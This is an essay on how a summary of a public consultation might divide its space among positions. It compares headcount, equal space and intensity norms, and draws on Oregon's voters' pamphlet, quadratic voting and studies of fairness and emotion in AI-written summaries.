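People who select by judgment can miss groups too. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) examined past deliberations in which participants proposed questions for a panel of experts and a moderator chose a few. Questions selected by an algorithm or written by a language model generally represented the participants better than the moderator's choices did. The researchers judged what participants wanted by how closely a question's text resembled the one they had proposed, which is only a rough guide.

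An audit from April 2026 shows what can go wrong without a rule for representation. In *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters (2026) had an older summarization algorithm select ten of 75 comments from the Bowling Green discussion. Infrastructure and transit made up 21% of the comments but got none of the ten places. Urban planning and the environment made up 16% and got five, while education and youth made up 9% and got three.

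With 75 comments and ten places, each place represents 7.5 comments, so a topic with 21% of the comments would get two places in a proportional selection. But people who comment on the same topic, such as traffic, may want different things, so the audit also estimated which comments had similar content and how much influence each one had on the selection. By this estimate, calls for better traffic flow, internet and cable TV were underrepresented. The researchers call this test exploratory because text similarity doesn't always show which comments agree.

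### Putting views in proportional order

Order also affects emphasis, because some readers stop early. If the cemetery summary covers the positions from largest to smallest, readers get through 240 words about A before they learn that anyone disagrees. A *proportional ranking* avoids this by keeping each position's share of the space roughly proportional to its headcount at every point where a reader might stop. Grossi lists representative rankings among the main ways online platforms can show participants the state of a discussion.

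The D'Hondt method, which many countries use to allocate seats in parliament, can produce such a ranking. It divides each position's number of holders by one more than the number of sentences the position already has, and gives the next sentence to the position with the highest result. A starts with 60 and gets the first sentence. Its figure then drops to 30, which is still higher than C's 25, so A also gets the second sentence. A's figure is now 20, so C gets the third.

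If the summary has 20 sentences of 20 words each, the first seven go to A, A, C, A, A, C and A. B first appears in the eighth or ninth sentence, depending on how the writer breaks a tie, and D appears in one of the last four. In total, A gets 12 sentences, B two, C five and D one, which match the 240, 40, 100 and 20 words that the headcount norm gives them.

A summary that switched views this often would be hard to read, so a writer might use the method only for the opening paragraph or a list of quotations. The method also can't help D much, because someone who reads three quarters of the summary still won't know that D exists.

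### Who gets counted

A headcount treats respondents equally, but people choose whether to answer a consultation, so those who do may not resemble the people the council serves. If B's supporters are three times as likely to answer as A's, perhaps because they have relatives buried in the cemetery, a town that favors A by 18 to one will produce answers that favor A by only six to one. A summary that divides its space in proportion to those answers would overstate the town's support for B.

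Comments on US environmental rules show how much the balance of opinion can vary. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) analyzed 70,075 comments to the Environmental Protection Agency, mostly on high-profile proposals. Each proposal received between 71 and 18,200 comments. About 60% of the comments expressed opposition and 26% expressed support. In a comparison sample of comments on other proposals, opposition was 19 percentage points lower. The comments alone don't show whether the high-profile proposals were less popular or publicity mainly brought out opponents.

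A council that wants to know what the town thinks can survey a random sample of residents, or recruit participants to match the population, as Fish and colleagues did. If it has only consultation responses, its summary should say "60 of the 100 people who responded" rather than "60% of residents".

The council also has to decide whom to count. Some descendants of the people buried in the cemetery have probably moved away, and counting only residents would leave them out. Counting everyone who writes in would let people with no connection to the town change each view's share of the space.

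### Are comments votes?

Campaigns make the problem harder. Suppose a local group writes a letter about the promise to the families, and 50 more residents sign and send it. B now has 60 of 150 respondents, so its share of the summary rises from 40 words to 160. A drops from 240 words to 160, although none of its supporters have changed their minds. The letters come from 50 different people who have each said what they want, unlike repeat submissions from one person.

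US federal agencies have long faced this question. Before adopting a rule, an agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider the public's comments, and campaigns can send thousands of identical ones. The usual view is that comments are not votes. The agency has to follow the law and the evidence, so one comment that identifies an error in its cost estimate should matter more than thousands that only express opposition. Commenters are also self-selected, and the number of comments on each side partly reflects which side has the money and staff to run a campaign.

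Nina Mendelson, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argued in *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail* (2011) that agencies are too quick to dismiss such comments when they concern values. Laws often leave agencies to decide questions that technical expertise can't answer, such as how much a cleaner river is worth. An ordinary citizen's view on those questions is relevant even without data. Mendelson wanted agencies to take large numbers of comments about values seriously and respond to them, but not to treat them as a binding vote.

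The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, offers practical guidance in Recommendation 2021-1 on mass comments, computer-generated comments and comments sent under a false name. It encourages agencies to use software to find identical comments, so that staff don't have to read the same letter thousands of times. It doesn't settle how much weight agencies should give to the number of people who support a position.

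Mendelson's distinction fits the cemetery dispute. The archives can show whether the town made a promise, so 50 letters asserting that it did add nothing. But if 50 people write that the promise should come before new homes, the council learns that 50 people hold that view, which is what a headcount measures. The argument that comments are not votes is also weaker for a summary than for a decision, because the council can be told how many people hold a view without being obliged to agree with them.

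Whichever view the council takes, it has to know whether the senders are real. A language model can write 50 differently worded letters as easily as 50 identical ones, so looking for matching text is no longer enough.

### Counting as evidence

Apart from fairness, another reason people sometimes count supporters is that a view with many of them seems more likely to be right. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if each person is more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows.

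How much a headcount counts as evidence depends heavily on whether people formed their views independently. On the factual question of whether the town made the promise, suppose each person's memory is right 60% of the time. If the odds that it did start even, one person who remembers a promise raises them to 1.5 to 1. Ten people who remember it independently raise them to about 58 to 1, because each person multiplies the odds by 1.5. But if nine of the ten are repeating what the first one told them, the odds are still only 1.5 to 1.

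Copying therefore removes most of a headcount's value as evidence, but it doesn't make the headcount less fair. A resident who signs someone else's letter still has a view, and has as much right to be counted as the person who wrote it. The fairness argument also doesn't depend on whether a question of values has a correct answer for the majority to find.

The summary can serve both purposes by reporting how many people hold a view and how many of them sent the same text. For B after the campaign, it could say that 60 people want the town to keep its promise and that 50 of them signed the same letter.

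## Equal space for every position

Unlike the headcount norm, which treats people as equals, the equal-space norm treats views as equals, because readers have to weigh the considerations on each side. Council members deciding about the cemetery need to understand each consideration once. After they have read that the town is short of homes, hearing it from another 59 residents shows them how popular the argument is but doesn't make it a better argument.

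Under this norm every position has a weight of 1, so with four positions each gets a quarter of the summary.

| Position | People | Words by headcount | Words with equal space | Words per holder with equal space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: build | 60 | 240 | 100 | 1.7 |
| B: promise to families | 10 | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| C: green space | 25 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| D: build with consent | 5 | 20 | 100 | 20 |

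D gains the most, going from 20 words to 100. The summary can then explain why D's holders think the decision belongs to the descendants, how the town might ask them, and what should happen if they disagree. A loses 140 words, and each of its holders gets a twelfth of the space that each holder of D gets.

Someone who thinks a summary should treat residents as equals will find that ratio hard to accept. A defender of equal space could reply that residents can reasonably ask the writer to state their view well enough for the council to understand it, but not to give each of them an equal share of the words. For 60 people who say much the same thing, 100 words may be enough. The reply is weaker if the people who hold A have different reasons, such as high rents, long commutes and grown children who can't afford to stay, because A's 100 words then have to explain more than D's.

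### Mill on minority opinions

John Stuart Mill argued for helping minority views in *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He considered lasting conflicts such as property against equality, cooperation against competition, and liberty against discipline. Mill thought that each side has something the other lacks, and that very few people are impartial enough to find the right balance by themselves. In his view, the balance has to come out of a contest, which works only if people defend both sides with equal freedom, talent and energy.

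Mill wrote that if either opinion on such a question deserves "not merely to be tolerated, but to be encouraged and countenanced", it is the one in the minority at that time and place, because it represents neglected interests. The minority doesn't have to be right overall. Mill's example was Rousseau, who attacked modern civilization when nearly all educated people admired it. He thought the admirers were closer to the truth, but that Rousseau supplied truths they were missing, such as the value of a simple life.

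Mill conceded that open debate often makes partisans more stubborn, but he expected calmer bystanders who hear both sides to benefit. A council reading a summary is in roughly the same position as those bystanders.

Strictly applied, this argument supports unequal space. If council members have heard about the housing shortage for years, Mill's reasoning would favor giving B and D more room than A, since A needs less help. The argument also applies only to great open questions. Mill claimed only that dissenters in general probably have something worth hearing, even when everyone else is right. That is a reason to include a lone resident's view, but not to give it as many words as a view held by 60 people.

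### Representing discourses instead of people

Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008), in *Discursive Representation*, argue that democratic forums can represent *discourses* as well as people. A discourse is a shared way of understanding an issue, with its own assumptions about who can act and what motivates them. On criminal justice, for example, they list four discourses, which explain crime by the psychology of criminals, rational choice, social causes and offenders' dislocation from society. These lead, respectively, to retribution, deterrence, social policy and restorative justice. A small group could include someone to speak for each discourse.

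Supporters of equal space mainly argue that policies improve when people criticize them from every relevant angle, and that the number of people behind each angle doesn't matter for this purpose. They would even value a view that nobody holds. The Catholic Church used to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood, presumably for this reason.

Dryzek and Niemeyer think proportional representation may even do harm. When most members of a group lean one way, discussion tends to push the group further that way, so a forum that mirrors the public may end up more extreme than the public. They also cite experiments in which a message's weight depended more on how often people repeated it than on how many people presented it. If the same is true of written summaries, repeating A's case could influence readers in a way that a count of its supporters would not.

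They also argue that most people take part in several discourses, which may conflict. A government employee may prefer one party on moral grounds but vote for another to protect their job, so the vote expresses only part of what that person thinks. Similarly, a resident may want new homes and still feel bound by the promise to the families. If the writer counts that resident under A, the concern about the promise disappears from the headcount. Under the equal-space norm, it still gets its full share as long as B is on the list.

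These arguments are about forums whose members talk to each other. The argument about criticism easily extends to a summary, because a council member can learn of an objection by reading it as well as by hearing it. The argument about groups becoming more extreme applies only if the council goes on to discuss what it has read. Dryzek and Niemeyer ask only that every relevant discourse have an articulate representative, which a summary might achieve without equal space, for example with 60 words for one position and 120 for another.

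Someone still has to decide which discourses are relevant. One method Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest is *Q methodology*, in which people sort 35 to 60 statements about an issue from "most agree" to "most disagree". Factor analysis, a statistical technique, then identifies a few typical ways of sorting the statements and measures how closely each person matches each one. A council could draw up its list of positions from these typical sortings, and one resident could partly match several.

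Dryzek and Niemeyer acknowledge that different methods may yield different discourses, and that their approach risks giving power to unaccountable social scientists. Their remedies include using only statements from ordinary political language, asking people whether the description of their discourse fits, and inviting public comment on the result. A council could do much the same by publishing its list of positions before anyone writes the summary.

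### Equal statements in Oregon's voters' pamphlet

Oregon has put a version of the equal-space norm into law. In its Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of randomly selected voters studies a ballot measure and writes statements for the official voters' pamphlet. Under *ORS 250.139*, a section of the Oregon Revised Statutes, the panel meets for three to five days and gives supporters and opponents equal time unless most panelists decide otherwise. Under *ORS 250.141*, the panel can file one statement for the measure and one against, of up to 250 words each, regardless of how many panelists take each side. If they all agree, the pamphlet can print "No panelist took this position" for the other side.

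The current law dates from 2011, but a 2010 panel already gave each side its own statement. According to a collection of the printed statements from the Citizens' Initiative Review (2021), 21 of the 24 panelists opposed Measure 73, a proposal to lengthen sentences for repeat sex offenders and repeat drunk drivers. The 21 opponents used about 140 words and the three supporters about 120. If the panel had divided the same total by headcount, the supporters would have had about 32 words, enough for perhaps two of their six reasons.

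Each statement's heading gave the number of panelists who took that position, so voters didn't have to guess the split from the length of the statements. Giving the numbers is the simplest way to answer the objection that equal space creates false balance. The cemetery summary could do this by adding four words, "60 of 100 residents," to A's section.

However, the pamphlet did not give both sides equal emphasis overall. The panel also published five findings that a majority of its members supported, and two of these findings repeated points from the opponents' statement. Voters who read the whole pamphlet therefore read twice that the measure would give prosecutors more leverage and that mandatory minimum sentences had not proved a significant deterrent. A council that gives each position 100 words and then adds a "main findings" section could upset the balance in the same way.

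Giving each side equal space doesn't always produce texts of equal length. In 2012, a Citizens' Initiative Review panel split 19 to 5 in favor of Measure 85, which proposed using corporate tax refunds for schools. The five opponents wrote about 240 words and the 19 supporters about 180. Treating the equal share as a maximum is sensible for a summary too, because some positions take longer to explain and padding the others wouldn't help anyone.

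Some later reviews left out the headcount. When a Phoenix panel considered pension reform in 2014, it gave voters one statement of arguments for and another of arguments against, without saying how its members had split. A supermajority of the panel approved both statements.

Oregon's pamphlet has also carried paid arguments. According to the summary of a 2021 bill in the Oregon Legislature, anyone for or against a statewide measure could submit one for $1,200. That rule gives space to each payer rather than each side, so the side with more money can fill more pages. The bill proposed letting people pay $100 to appear in a list of supporters or opponents instead.

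### Equal Coverage

Research on AI summaries has mostly used proportional measures of fairness. Zhang and colleagues, for example, defined both ratio fairness and equal fairness but tested only ratio fairness, because they thought a summary should follow the distribution of its source. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* that ratio fairness ignores repetition in the source.

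In their example, 67% of a product's reviews are positive and mostly discuss the same two topics. The other 33% are negative and spread evenly over four topics. A proportional summary has to give about two thirds of its space to the positive reviews, so it may repeat a compliment while leaving out a complaint. Suppose, for instance, that each review raises one topic and the summary has six sentences.

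| Rule | Sentences on positive reviews | Sentences on negative reviews | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 4 | 2 | Repeats both compliments and omits two complaints |
| Equal space for positive and negative | 3 | 3 | Repeats one compliment and omits one complaint |
| Equal Coverage | 2 | 4 | Covers each topic once |

Li and colleagues also point out that language models can use words such as "most" and "a few". A summary can then show that a view is popular without giving it extra space.

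Their measure, *Equal Coverage*, compares how well a summary covers the documents in different groups, such as positive and negative reviews. A summary sentence covers a document if the document implies it. For example, "the battery died after two days" implies "some buyers had battery problems". The calculation has four steps:

1. A language model splits the summary into simple sentences with one fact each, and a filter removes repeats.
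2. A second model estimates, for every document and every sentence, the probability that the document implies the sentence.
3. The average of these probabilities over all documents is p, and the average over the documents in group k is p_k.
4. The score is the average distance between the groups and the whole:

EC = (|p − p_1| + |p − p_2| + … + |p − p_K|) / K

where K is the number of groups. A score of 0 means that the summary covers all groups equally well, and a higher score means that it is less fair.

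In the table's last row, every review implies exactly one of the six sentences, so both groups average 1/6 and the score is 0. In the first row, four sentences remain after the filter removes the repeats. Each positive review implies one of the four, which gives an average of 1/4. Only half of the negative reviews imply any of them, so their average is 1/8. The score is about 0.06.

Equal Coverage gives the average document in each group the same chance of being covered, but this can give positions unequal space. Suppose that 13 of C's holders write only about wildlife and 12 only about recreation, while everyone else's statements match their position's single argument. A summary with one sentence each for A, B and D and two for C scores 0, because every statement implies one of the five sentences. C gets 40% of the summary, compared with 25% under the equal-space norm. Equal Coverage therefore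 gives a position more space when its holders say different things, but not when more people say the same thing.

The formula only compares groups with each other, so a summary that covered no statements at all would also score 0. Anyone using the measure therefore has to check separately that the summary covers a reasonable amount of what people said.

Li and colleagues tested their measure against people's judgments. They took 25 sets of Amazon reviews for which Equal Coverage and proportional representation led to different verdicts on a GPT-3.5 summary. Three online workers rated each summary as leaning negative, fair or leaning positive. Their ratings fit Equal Coverage better in 17 cases and proportional representation better in eight.

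The workers' instructions in this test were to estimate what share of the distinct positive opinions and of the distinct negative opinions the summary mentioned, and to call it fair if the two shares were about equal. That is close to what Equal Coverage measures, and it leaves out how many reviewers held each opinion. The test is therefore decent evidence that the formula captures the researchers' own definition of fairness, which is how they describe the result. It doesn't show that people free to choose a definition would prefer this one, especially in a dispute about values.

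The researchers also looked for consistent leanings in 13 models available in 2024. In summaries of product reviews, all 13 favored negative reviews the most. In summaries of political tweets, they favored left-leaning authors and gave centrists the least coverage, while in summaries of news articles most of them favored right-leaning sources. These leanings were small (for product reviews, they averaged at most about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the models are now old. In 2026, *When Bigger Isn't Better* again found that models underrepresented centrist views, in summaries of news.

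### Which views get a full share

The list of positions matters more under the equal-space norm than under any other. Suppose ten more residents answer the town's question, each with a proposal that nobody else supports. There are now 14 positions with about 29 words each. The ten newcomers get 286 words in total, which leaves 114 for the original 100 residents.

Large groups can exploit the norm too. If A's 60 holders present six reasons for building as six separate positions, the summary has nine positions and A's side gets 267 words, more than the 240 it would get by headcount. This resembles the clone problem in voting, and large groups may find it easiest to exploit because they have more people to write the variations.

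Defenders of equal space can reply that the writer should decide which positions count as separate, whatever labels the residents use. One test is whether the council could satisfy one group without satisfying the other. New homes could help with both rents and commutes, so those two reasons would stay within A. B and C would count separately, since a park elsewhere would satisfy only the people who hold C. This test prevents the most obvious splitting, but the writer has to guess what would satisfy people.

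Oregon avoids the problem because a ballot measure has only two sides, and the panelists can't add a third. The equal-space norm is easiest to defend in cases like this, where the people writing the summary don't choose which positions to include. When the question is open, whoever lists the positions largely decides how the space is divided.

### Setting a minimum size

A writer could exclude lone proposals by requiring a minimum number of holders. But space would then depend on headcount again, and one person could make a bigger difference than under the headcount norm. If the minimum is five, D just qualifies and gets 100 words. If one of its holders then withdraws, D gets nothing and the other three positions get 133 words each. Under the headcount norm, D would lose only about four words.

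Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) ran into the same difficulty in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, which used Equal Coverage to train models to write fairer summaries. To make examples of fairer and less fair summaries, they removed 10% of the documents in a set, taking them from a group that the original summary had covered too much or too little. They did this only for groups with more than 10% of the documents, since a smaller group could disappear altogether. In the cemetery example, neither B, with exactly 10%, nor D, with 5%, would qualify. Small groups still counted in the score, but the limit on making examples meant that a method designed to stop large groups from dominating helped small groups less directly.

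A minimum size checks whether a view has real support in the town, and numbers stop mattering once a position qualifies. But numbers still decide whether a small position appears at all, which is the most important question for that position. The writer could instead admit views on their merits, for instance by asking whether a proposal is relevant and feasible. This avoids counting people but requires judging the quality of their reasons.

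The sources for the norm differ on how much support a position needs to be included. In Oregon, one dissenting panelist is enough for a side to get a statement, but a side with no supporters gets only a notice that nobody took it. Dryzek and Niemeyer think even a view without supporters may be worth presenting if it exposes a weakness in the policy.

For the cemetery summary, a workable compromise is to group the ten lone proposals as a fifth position, "other suggestions". Each position then gets 80 words, which leaves eight for each lone proposal. That is enough to name it but not to argue for it, and the council can look up the full answer if a proposal seems promising.

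## More space for what people care about most

The people who hold B care three times as much about the cemetery as the people who hold A, but this doesn't affect how much space either group gets under the headcount or equal-space norm. It does under the intensity norm, which rests on the idea that a view matters in proportion to what is at stake for the people who hold it. If the town moves the cemetery, one resident will see workers dig up their mother's grave. Another, who already owns a house, will be mildly pleased that other people can find one. Defenders of the intensity norm can say that they also treat people as equals, because they give equal weight to equal concerns.

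### An intense minority and a mild majority

Robert Dahl thought democracies should treat citizens as political equals, but saw that strong feelings make this harder. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), he considered a case in which a majority slightly prefers one policy and a minority strongly prefers another. He wrote that even someone who accepts majority rule when both sides care equally might find it intolerable in this case. *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) includes this passage alongside one from Henry Mayo. Mayo conceded that it would offend common sense and fair play for a lukewarm majority to overrule passionate dissenters, but called these terms artificial.

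Kendall and Carey begin with two couples deciding how to spend an evening. They could play bridge, go to the movies, listen to chamber music or chat. Three of them have only mild preferences. The fourth, Mr. Smith, is exhausted, has listened to chamber music all afternoon and badly wants to chat. Some theorists conclude that he should get his way because this is fairer and less likely to cause a quarrel.

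Only one of those two reasons is about fairness. The other also applies to the cemetery. If ten families are ready to sue the town or stand in front of the diggers, the council should know before it votes. But a group with no real grievance can threaten trouble too, so this is a reason to warn the council and doesn't show that B deserves more space. Kendall and Carey reject the view that intense preferences should prevail just because they are intense. A guest who learned that strong feelings always win might start to exaggerate theirs.

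According to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of student notes on the book, Dahl concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule can solve the problem. He was writing about decisions, in which one side has to lose. The problem is easier to handle in a summary, because one side can get extra words without getting its way.

### Strong wants and strong convictions

People can care intensely about something that barely affects them. In *Intense Preferences, Strong Beliefs and Democratic Decision-Making* (1988), Peter Jones asks whether the strength of a judgment or belief should influence decisions as the strength of a want should, and questions whether intensity is relevant to matters of judgment. He also examines whether pressure groups, vote trading and systems that let voters spread points over several issues can be criticized for treating intense wants and strong beliefs alike.

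A person's wants and convictions can conflict. Kendall and Carey describe a man with a month's pay in his hand who wants more than anything to disappear and start again, but goes home to his miserable family out of duty. They think it distorts ordinary language to say he "prefers" to go home.

Suppose four of B's ten holders have relatives in the cemetery, while the other six have no connection to it but firmly believe that a town must keep its word. All ten rate how much they care at 9 out of 10. If the council adds up these ratings to divide the space, B gets 91 words. If it counts only how much the decision would affect each person, and the six would rate that at 2, B gets 54.

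There is a good case for counting the six in full. The people with the most to lose may be unable to speak for themselves, like descendants who have moved away and never heard about the consultation. A rule that counted only personal stakes would also favor selfish answers over public-spirited ones, giving a builder hoping for the contract more space than a neighbor who objects on principle.

But being certain doesn't make someone right. If conviction counts in full, residents who have never doubted their view get more space than those who ended up at a 6 after considering both sides. Counting conviction also fits poorly with the norm's own theory of fairness, which is based on what people stand to gain or lose. The six want the council to accept that promises bind, and the way to assess that claim is to look at their reasons.

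The council can collect answers before it settles this. It can ask residents how the decision would affect them and, separately, how strongly they hold their view. It could then report in the summary that four of the ten have family graves in the cemetery.

### Adding up ratings or averaging them

Suppose each resident rates from 0 to 10 how much the decision matters to them. *Summed intensity* weights a position by the sum of its holders' ratings, which is the number of holders times their mean rating. *Mean intensity* weights it by the mean rating alone, regardless of how many people hold it.

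| Position | People | Mean rating | Words by headcount | Words by summed intensity | Words by mean intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: build | 60 | 3 | 240 | 182 | 57 |
| B: promise to families | 10 | 9 | 40 | 91 | 171 |
| C: green space | 25 | 4 | 100 | 101 | 76 |
| D: build with consent | 5 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 95 |

Summed intensity is a headcount weighted by how much each person cares. Each point on the scale adds about one word to the summary, so a typical holder of A adds three words and a typical holder of B adds nine. A still gets the most space, but B's space more than doubles. D gains only five words, because its holders are few and don't care much more than the average resident.

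Mean intensity puts B first, with three times as many words as A. It can also reduce a position's space when more people support it. If ten neighbors who care only a little, each with a rating of 3, join B, its mean drops from 9 to 6 and its space from 171 words to 133. Under summed intensity, the same ten people would raise B's space from 91 words to 113. Mean intensity can also give one person more space than a large group. One resident with a new proposal and a rating of 10 would get 129 words, while A's 60 holders would share 39.

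Summed intensity fits the theory of fairness better than average intensity. If everyone's stake matters, a position should not lose space when more people have a stake in it. Unlike averages, sums also stay the same when the writer splits or merges positions.

But summed intensity protects an intense minority less as the majority grows. If 600 people held A instead of 60, still with a mean rating of 3, B would get 18 words. Someone who thinks that no number of mild preferences should drown out a family's grief will find this unacceptable, and may prefer mean intensity despite its faults.

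Averages can also hide people with a great deal at stake. A's mean of 3 could come from 12 residents who urgently need a home and answer 7, and 48 who like the idea and answer 2. Under summed intensity, those 12 contribute 85 of A's words, nearly as many as B gets in total. Under mean intensity, the other 48 lower A's average and so reduce its space. If the writer listed the 12 as a separate position, they would get 104 words.

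### Ratings, effort and emotional language

The easiest way to measure intensity is to ask people for a rating. Surveys often use a *Likert scale*, which offers answers ranging from, for example, "strongly against" to "strongly in favor". But nothing stops respondents from giving strong answers on every issue. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) warn that on partisan issues, the people who choose the strongest answer may include both those who care deeply and those who are only repeating their party's line.

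Another option is to judge how much people care by their effort, such as coming to the hearing or writing three pages. Effort is harder to fake than a rating, but it depends on time, money and confidence. A retired resident can attend every meeting about the cemetery, while a nurse on night shifts who desperately needs a home may send two lines from a phone. The political scientist Ian Shapiro makes a related complaint in *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy*, that people with intense preferences and abundant resources can easily hijack institutions meant to encourage deliberation.

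A writer or a language model could instead judge intensity from the wording of the answers. "They looked us in the eye and promised" suggests more concern than "I would prefer that the graves remain." This requires no extra question, so a council can use it after a consultation has closed. But some people write calmly about things that matter enormously to them, and others use exclamation marks about parking. Cavaillé and colleagues distinguish the strength of an emotional reaction from the strength of a preference, which may or may not come from emotion. A family facing eviction could describe its situation in entirely flat language. (Whether emotion makes an argument more convincing is a separate question.)

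### Limited budgets and quadratic voting

A fourth method makes people choose which issue matters most to them. In a simple version proposed by Casella and Gelman in *A Simple Scheme to Improve the Efficiency of Referenda* (2008), voters get one vote on each of several proposals and one bonus vote to use on any of them. If everyone who holds B used their bonus vote on the cemetery and nobody else did, B would count as 20 people and get 73 words.

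*Quadratic voting* allows finer distinctions. As Posner and Weyl (2017) define it, people buy as many votes as they wish and pay the square of that number. In surveys, they pay from a fixed budget of credits:

cost of v votes = v² credits

One vote on an issue costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. With 100 credits, a resident can buy ten votes on one issue or five on each of four.

Because the credits required are the square of the number of votes, each additional vote on an issue takes more credits than the last. Suppose a resident cares about the cemetery and a bus route in the ratio 4 to 3, and each vote on an issue is worth as much to them as the one before. If every vote took one credit, their best choice would be to spend all 100 on the cemetery, and the bus route would appear not to matter to them. Under the square rule, their best choice is eight votes on the cemetery for 64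 credits and six on the bus route for 36, which matches the 4 to 3 ratio of their concerns.

Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues tested this on registered US voters in *Quadratic voting in the wild* (2017). About 1,000 people rated ten policy proposals on a seven-point scale, another 1,000 or so spent 100 credits on the same proposals, and a third group of similar size did both. People revised their answers about five times on average with credits, compared with once on the rating scale. In the group that did both, 13.1% gave the strongest rating to at least eight of the ten proposals, but only 7.2% cast three or more votes on that many. One respondent gave strong ratings to every proposal except sending troops to fight ISIS, then spent credits on only three: the minimum wage, taxes on the wealthy and equal pay for women.

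The researchers also asked people which issues they wanted to learn how to act on. People who strongly supported a proposal on the rating scale asked for this information 42.3% of the time. Among supporters who used credits, the share was lower for those who bought three votes and higher for those who bought more. The credits therefore revealed differences among supporters that the rating scale did not, although ticking a box to ask for information is a weak sign of commitment.

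Cavaillé and colleagues used more demanding tests. In October 2018, they gave 3,551 Americans one of three surveys on ten policies: a rating scale, the same scale followed by a question about how much each issue mattered to them personally, or quadratic voting. Respondents then decided how much of a possible $100 lottery prize they would give to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, some of them could write to senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage.

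The plain rating scale did reasonably well, since people with stronger ratings donated more, but quadratic voting was better at distinguishing donors from non-donors. In the later tasks, the difference in behavior between people at the low and high ends of the measure was at least twice as large with quadratic voting as with the rating scale. Adding the importance question to the rating scale increased the difference by at most half, and the improvement was never statistically clear. The later samples were too small to show whether quadratic voting beat ratings combined with the importance question.

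The study also provides some evidence that intensity reflects what people have at stake. On the rating scale, nearly everyone strongly favored equal pay for men and women. With quadratic voting, people who cast more votes for equal pay were more likely to be women. People who had just had children or planned to also cast more votes for paid parental leave.

However, the researchers define intensity by what people are willing to do about an issue, and a person can have a lot at stake without doing anything. Using prize money made the donation test less dependent on wealth, but letters still favor people who find writing easy. A measure that predicts donations and letter writing well may repeat the bias against the nurse with no time.

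Quadratic voting is also more demanding for respondents. In this study, 6% of people dropped out of the quadratic voting survey, compared with 1% for the other surveys. Quarfoot and colleagues found no such difference in completion, but their respondents rated quadratic voting slightly less enjoyable (7.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5). Some felt that the budget stopped them from saying what they thought. Others may have bought votes on issues they were neutral about to use up leftover credits. Dropouts matter more to a council than to a pollster, because a resident who gives up on the form gets no space in the summary.

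The method also requires a vote on several issues. If the town asks only about the cemetery, residents have nothing else to spend credits on, and everyone can buy ten votes. The council would have to ask about other matters too, and which ones it chose would affect the result. People who hold B would spend more on the cemetery if the rest of the list were about parking than if it included closing the hospital. Cavaillé and colleagues did not test how changing the list affects people's votes. For a single question, asking residents for a rating and a few facts about how the decision affects them may be the best a council can do.

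### Comparing one person's 9 with another's

Even honest ratings may mean different things. One resident might save a 10 for matters of life and death, while another gives it to anything annoying. Dahl admitted that he was puzzled about what could justify judgments of intensity, and Douglas Morgan of Northwestern University called this puzzlement peculiar in his reply. People do compare intensities in ordinary life, and nobody at the dinner would doubt that Mr. Smith cared most. But the formula counts one stranger's 9 as three times as much concern as another stranger's 3, and it is harder to be confident in that comparison.

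Describing the points on the scale helps. The form could define 10 as "this would change my daily life or my family's for years" and 3 as "I would notice, but soon get used to it". A credit budget handles the problem by giving everyone the same total to spend. But it measures how much people care about one issue relative to others, so someone with many serious worries may spend less on the cemetery than someone with few, even if they care about it equally. As Cavaillé and colleagues note, two people who each buy three votes may not care to the same extent.

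Exaggeration is a bigger threat, because people can gain space for their view by overstating how much they care. The next table allocates space by summed intensity and shows what happens if all of A's holders report 10, and then if everyone does.

| Ratings | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 182 | 91 | 101 | 25 |
| All of A's holders report 10 | 294 | 44 | 49 | 12 |
| Everyone reports 10 | 240 | 40 | 100 | 20 |

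A gains 112 words, and B's honest holders lose more than half of theirs. Once the other groups notice and do the same, everyone reports 10 and the shares are the same as under the headcount norm. Mean intensity fails in the same way, except that each position ends up with 100 words, as under the equal-space norm. So the intensity norm changes the summary only as long as enough people don't exaggerate.

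A limited budget discourages exaggeration. If the ratings in the example were votes, a holder of A would normally spend 9 credits on the cemetery. Casting 10 votes would use all 100 credits and leave none for other issues. Groups can still get around this limit by coordinating, since ten friends who cast one vote each spend 10 credits in total, while one person would need 100 to cast ten votes. Weyl (2015) calculated in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* that such collusion typically makes the results less efficient, but only slightly in plausible cases. That analysis is about decisions. People have less to gain from influencing a summary than a vote, which probably makes organized cheating less likely but also gives them less reason to answer carefully.

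Some people instead understate their concern, especially if they are used to officials ignoring them. Suppose B's families have complained about the cemetery for years without a reply, and now answer 5 where they once would have answered 9. B's summed share drops from 91 words to 56, so under the intensity norm the families get less space because the town neglected them. A credit budget solves only part of this problem, since people who think the cemetery is a lost cause may spend their credits elsewhere.

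Questions about circumstances are more reliable than questions about feelings. Whether someone has a parent in the cemetery, or has spent three years on a waiting list for a home, doesn't depend on how they use a rating scale or how hopeful they are. The council can often check such facts, which makes exaggeration riskier. These facts don't show exactly how much anyone cares, but they could help the council spot a group whose ratings look too high or too low.

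### Emotion lost in AI summaries

If the council relies on wording to judge intensity, an AI summarizer may remove that evidence. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) studied the summaries that three web browsers produced for 13,777 US political news articles. A language model rated the anger and fear in each article and summary as absent, moderate or strong. On average, the browsers toned down anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it and introduced it in 2.3% of those that didn't. Microsoft Edge toned down anger in 73% of angry articles, Google Chrome in 53% and Perplexity Comet in 42%.

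The browsers toned down fear much less often, in 21.2% of the articles that expressed it. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) suggests why. It describes a system for making news less upsetting that reduced anger by about 29% but barely changed fear. Replacing words such as "outrage" with neutral ones such as "reported" removed much of the anger, but the fear came from the events themselves, such as wars and disasters.

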